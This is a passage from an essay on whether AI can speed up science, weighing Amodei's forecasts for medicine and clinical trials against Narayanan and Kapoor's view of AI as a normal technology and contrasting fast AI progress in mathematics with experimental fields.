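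He does not expect a century of progress in a single year, because researchers would still have to repeat some experiments and redesign equipment an "irreducible" number of times.

Amodei's tenfold speed-up requires large savings in experiment time as well as faster thinking. Even if the thinking takes almost no time, a project that now spends half its time on experiments can go ten times faster only if the experiments take a fifth as long. If experiments take up 80% of the time, they must take an eighth as long. Amodei expects AI to choose experiments better and invent new ways to measure. He also points out that many discoveries are independent, so laboratories could pursue them at the same time. Ten times as many projects could bring ten times as much progress without any single project going faster, but they would need far more laboratory space, equipment and animals.

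Clinical trials are the hardest part to speed up. Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, and weaker effects do require larger trials. To detect an effect reliably, a trial needs roughly 16/d² patients per group, where d is the effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. That is about 1,600 patients per group when d is 0.1, but only 64 when d is 0.5.

However, researchers also have to look for harm in a trial. No matter how well the drug works, they have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 1,000. If the harm takes five years to appear, they have to wait that long unless they find an early sign of it. In a later interview, Amodei suggested that better drugs might bring trials down to one year. Ruxandra Teslo replied in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*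 that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress. Amodei's best example is the COVID-19 vaccines, which regulators approved in nine months, but those trials had enormous funding and researchers could measure infections within weeks.

In 2024, Amodei expected AI to help build better AI, but thought limits like those in the table would weaken the effect. But by January 2026, he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors by itself. The two views are compatible because his five limits apply mostly to work outside computers.

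His forecast for medicine has also become stronger. *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (Mion, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he again gave five to ten years for curing most diseases. In November he said in a video for investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Reece, 2026, *Disease relics*). EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) points out that his 2024 timeline was to begin only once powerful AI existed, and that he had set different goals for each disease. For instance, he had expected some rare cancers to persist and had thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

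### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will transform the economy much more slowly, over decades, as electricity did. Factories gained little from electric power for nearly 40 years, until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs around it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the outside world limits how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero learned chess in hours because it could play against itself without hurting anyone. Self-driving cars improved through a similar cycle of practice and new data, but this took more than two decades because developers had to keep each round of driving safe. Much of what organisations know is unwritten, so an AI would have to learn it on the job. Experiments on people and with economic policies can harm society, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that societies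 should not let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly.

They expect little improvement in some fields, however capable AI becomes, because part of the outcome is random ("irreducible error"). They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They do not consider a test in which people gave a £20 bonus to charity good evidence on the second prediction, because people often donate willingly.

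In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens replies that people can easily mistake a human limit for a limit of nature. Accuracy in predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% before AlphaFold reached about 90%. This is a good warning against assuming that human experts are close to the limit of what can be predicted. But AlphaFold had a large archive of measured structures to learn from, and researchers could check its predictions in the laboratory, whereas election forecasters can't rerun an election to find out how much of its result was chance.

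The reply also argues that slow institutions are weak evidence of how much AI could eventually change. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be right about the next few decades. Their later *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) objects to people adopting their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them, since a single product is little evidence about the long run. Their main argument would hold even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast, so an impressive new model does not refute it either. Fast, widespread adoption in medicine or other safety-critical work would be much better evidence against them.

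### Mathematics, where nobody has to measure

AI can progress quickly in mathematics because it does not have to wait for experiments. The axioms and rules are known exactly, and a program such as Lean can check a formal proof.

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a single year was four. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's Claude models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems.

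The work can also be quick and cheap. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer 2026) describes OpenAI's October release of results on 372 open problems. It estimates that a typical result took about three hours of computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000. By contrast, an engineer who changes an early step in chip manufacturing may wait three months to see the effect on a finished chip.

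But most of the problems were still too hard, even though they required no measurements. More than nine in ten of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI tried produced no result. Proofs also do not immediately change the physical world. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for the October results, though he expects that some of the ideas will eventually have them.

A fair comparison with an experimental science is hard to make. One possible measure in medicine is the number of new drugs approved. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. But most new drugs enter human trials years before approval, so even if AI made drug discovery ten times faster in 2026, the number of approvals might barely change until the 2030s. If the number stayed flat until then, we could not tell whether AI had failed to help or its drugs were still in trials.

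A better test would start with a fixed list of the 100 most-discussed open questions in, say, cell biology. Researchers would agree in advance on what counts as an answer, then record how many questions AI helped resolve each year and whether each answer came from old data or a new experiment. If AI quickly answered the questions that old data could settle but made slow progress on the rest, that would be good evidence that experiments were holding it back. A lower total than in mathematics would be much weaker evidence, because AI companies may have put more effort into mathematics, where they can check answers automatically.

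A discovery from September 2026 shows why it matters where an answer comes from. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that about 950 AI agents, working mostly on their own, found an enzyme system that resembles CRISPR by searching a huge database of DNA sequences that biologists had already recorded. Anthropic's experts did not yet know what the system does, and finding out will probably require experiments on living cells.
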